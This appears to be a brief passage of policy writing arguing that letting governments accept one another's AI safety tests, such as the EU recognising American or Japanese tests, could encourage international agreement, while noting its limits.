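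National rules are more likely to lead to an international agreement if other governments can substitute their own. For example, the EU could promise to accept American or Japanese safety tests that meet published criteria in place of its own. Developers there would then have a reason to want a good testing regime at home. This would do less to persuade a government that objects to testing altogether, and it would give other countries no influence over a model that its developer never intends to sell abroad.
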